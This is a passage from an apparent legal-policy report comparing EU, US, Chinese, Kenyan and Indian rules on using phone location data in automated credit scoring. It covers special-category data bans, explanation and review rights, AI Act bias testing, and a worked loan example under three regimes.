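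By that reasoning, one visit to a mosque, a union hall or a dialysis clinic could put a person's whole location trace off limits for consumer credit. Under the GDPR, a company can process special categories of data with the person's explicit consent, but the directive's prohibition has no exception for consent. A lender might delete the sensitive stops first, but the remaining ones, such as a halal butcher, could still suggest the person's religion. It is less clear whether a visit to district X, where four in five visitors belong to one ethnic group, would count as revealing ethnic origin. If a court decided that it did, it would find it hard to explain why a home address in a segregated city, which lenders need, did not.

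The European Union directive extends the prohibition to credit databases. Under Article 19, lenders may not process any special-category data or social network data that these databases contain. A credit bureau therefore could not supply a lender with data on a person's religion or illness as credit information.

Since 2013, China's regulation on the credit reporting industry has similarly forbidden credit reporting agencies to collect information on religious belief, genes, fingerprints, blood type, illness or medical history. Under the central bank's 2022 rules, credit information includes non-financial data that a company uses to judge someone's credit, and a company that supplies such information as a credit reporting business needs a licence. A licensed agency that recorded hospital visits would risk breaking the ban on collecting medical history. Lu and colleagues counted visits to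 "public-service" places, a category that combines hospitals with schools and government offices, but the regulation does not settle whether combining them is enough to comply.

### Explanations and human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

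Scoring companies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A person who had been refused a loan brought the case after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, declined to reveal how it weighted its data. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sold location scores to European lenders would itself have to comply with Article 22 if the lenders usually followed the scores, even if an employee entered each decision.

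In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula is not enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right.

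The invented borrower from the modelling studies shows how this would work for a movement score. Her visits had an entropy of 0.875, her average distance from home was 5 km, and the model put her chance of default at 10%. If the lender refused anyone above 8%, an entropy of 0.75 would have been enough for approval, because

z = −4.2 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 5 = −2.45,

which gives a 7.9% chance of default. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had spread her visits less evenly among the places she goes. That may satisfy the Court, and it would also show her that the refusal had nothing obvious to do with money. A US notice of refusal need not go that far.

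The Consumer Credit Directive adds a right that applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having staff make the final decision. The applicant can ask for an explanation of the logic and risks, state a view and request a review. Under Recital 56, the explanation should cover the main variables, and a review need not end in a loan. Lenders must also tell people when they have used automated processing to personalise the price or the offer. This goes somewhat beyond the US rules on counteroffers, but the notice does not have to mention location.

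China's privacy law also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and reject such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. Kenya's Act requires a company to notify a person in writing of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The person can then ask the company to reconsider. Reconsidering decisions could be expensive for an app lender that scores thousands of people a day if many applicants asked, but few are likely to, since they would first have to know that software alone had refused them.

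### Testing for bias

None of the rules above requires lenders to measure their approval rates by group. The EU's AI Act comes closest, classifying systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

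These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. One reason was the lack of technical standards, since a developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

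The delay also widens the exemption for existing systems. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender could launch a location score in November 2027 and stay exempt by keeping the same design. But lenders retrain their models as customers change, and Björkegren and Grissen's results suggest that a movement score would lose accuracy quickly. The exemption may therefore not last long if regulators treat retraining on new loans as a significant change.

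The same regulation lets developers use special-category data, such as ethnicity or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and a good audit of a location score would need such data. Developers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. In the North and South example, address-based estimates gave an adverse impact ratio of 0.82 when the true ratio was 0.25, which is the kind of evidence that would meet this condition. Developers must also protect the data with strong security and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

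Another condition bars other parties from accessing the data. Read literally, it would prevent a developer from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor such as Relman Colfax. The auditor might still send its test code to the developer and receive only the totals. This would protect applicants well, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the test on the right people.

### One GPS-scored loan under three sets of rules

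Suppose a lender offers €1,500, or its equivalent, through an Android app to someone with no credit history. The app records precise GPS positions for 60 days. The lender's model uses entropy, visits to clinics and mosques, and region scores, and it automatically refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8%.

| Step | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app records 60 days of GPS | No federal ban, but Google's rules forbid it | Hard to justify as necessary, and Google's rules forbid it | Forbidden; one reading allowed, for sign-up and identity checks |
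| The lender buys the trace from an advertising broker instead | Depends on the state and on any FTC order | Needs its own legal ground and must be necessary | Outside the rule on app permissions |
| The score counts visits to a mosque | Unlawful if a proxy for religion is the aim | Forbidden | Not addressed by the digital lending rules |
| The score counts visits to a clinic | Not barred by credit discrimination law as such | Forbidden if the visits reveal health | Not addressed by the digital lending rules |
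| The score uses region scores | Lawful unless intended as a proxy | Probably unlawful as not about the applicant's own finances | Not addressed by the digital lending rules |
| Software refuses the applicant | Specific reasons required | Explanation and human review on request | Complaint to the lender, then to the central bank's ombudsman |
| Bias testing | No general federal duty | Required from 2 December 2027 | Not required by the digital lending rules |

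The American lender would have the least to change. It could switch the app to approximate location, ask for consent, remove clinics and mosques from the location data, and name the district in its refusal letters. The European lender would probably have to stop using the location trace and ask for bank statements, which meet the necessity test far better.

The Indian lender would lose all the GPS data. The rules require it to collect at least the applicant's age, occupation and income, but set no limit on what else it may consider with consent. Bank records include the names of shops and clinics, so the lender could rebuild part of the location trace from the applicant's payments and score those payments much as CompuCredit did with its list of merchants.

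In all three places, the lender could also move location out of the credit score and into a fraud check. The AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk class for credit, the Consumer Credit Directive's limits on data apply to assessing creditworthiness, and India allows a single location reading for identity checks. One reading is enough to compare the phone's position with the address on the form. In the earlier example, that comparison wrongly flagged 558 honest applicants, 400 of them migrant workers.
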